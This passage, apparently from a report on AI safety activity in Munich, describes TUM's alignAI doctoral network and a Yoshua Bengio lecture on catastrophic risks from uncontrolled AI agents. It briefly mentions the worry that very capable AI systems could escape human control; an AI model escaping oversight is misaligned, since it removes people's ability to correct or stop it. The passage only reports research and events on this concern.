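Munich's universities and research institutes could supply speakers and supervisors. TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) coordinates alignAI, a network that trains 17 doctoral candidates across five universities, two research institutes and four industry organisations. It has €3.5 million in EU funding and opened in Munich on 12 May 2025. According to IEAI, the candidates work on aligning language models with values such as fairness, mainly for education, mental health and news. Most of this work is only loosely related to the worry that very capable systems could escape human control, although IEAI also listed projects on robustness and safety under attack. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio addressed loss of control directly in a lecture at the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in Munich on 23 October 2025. Bavaria's AI network, baiosphere,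 organised the lecture, which MCML announced in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks From Uncontrolled AI Agencies*. There is no record of either student group helping with the lecture or with alignAI.
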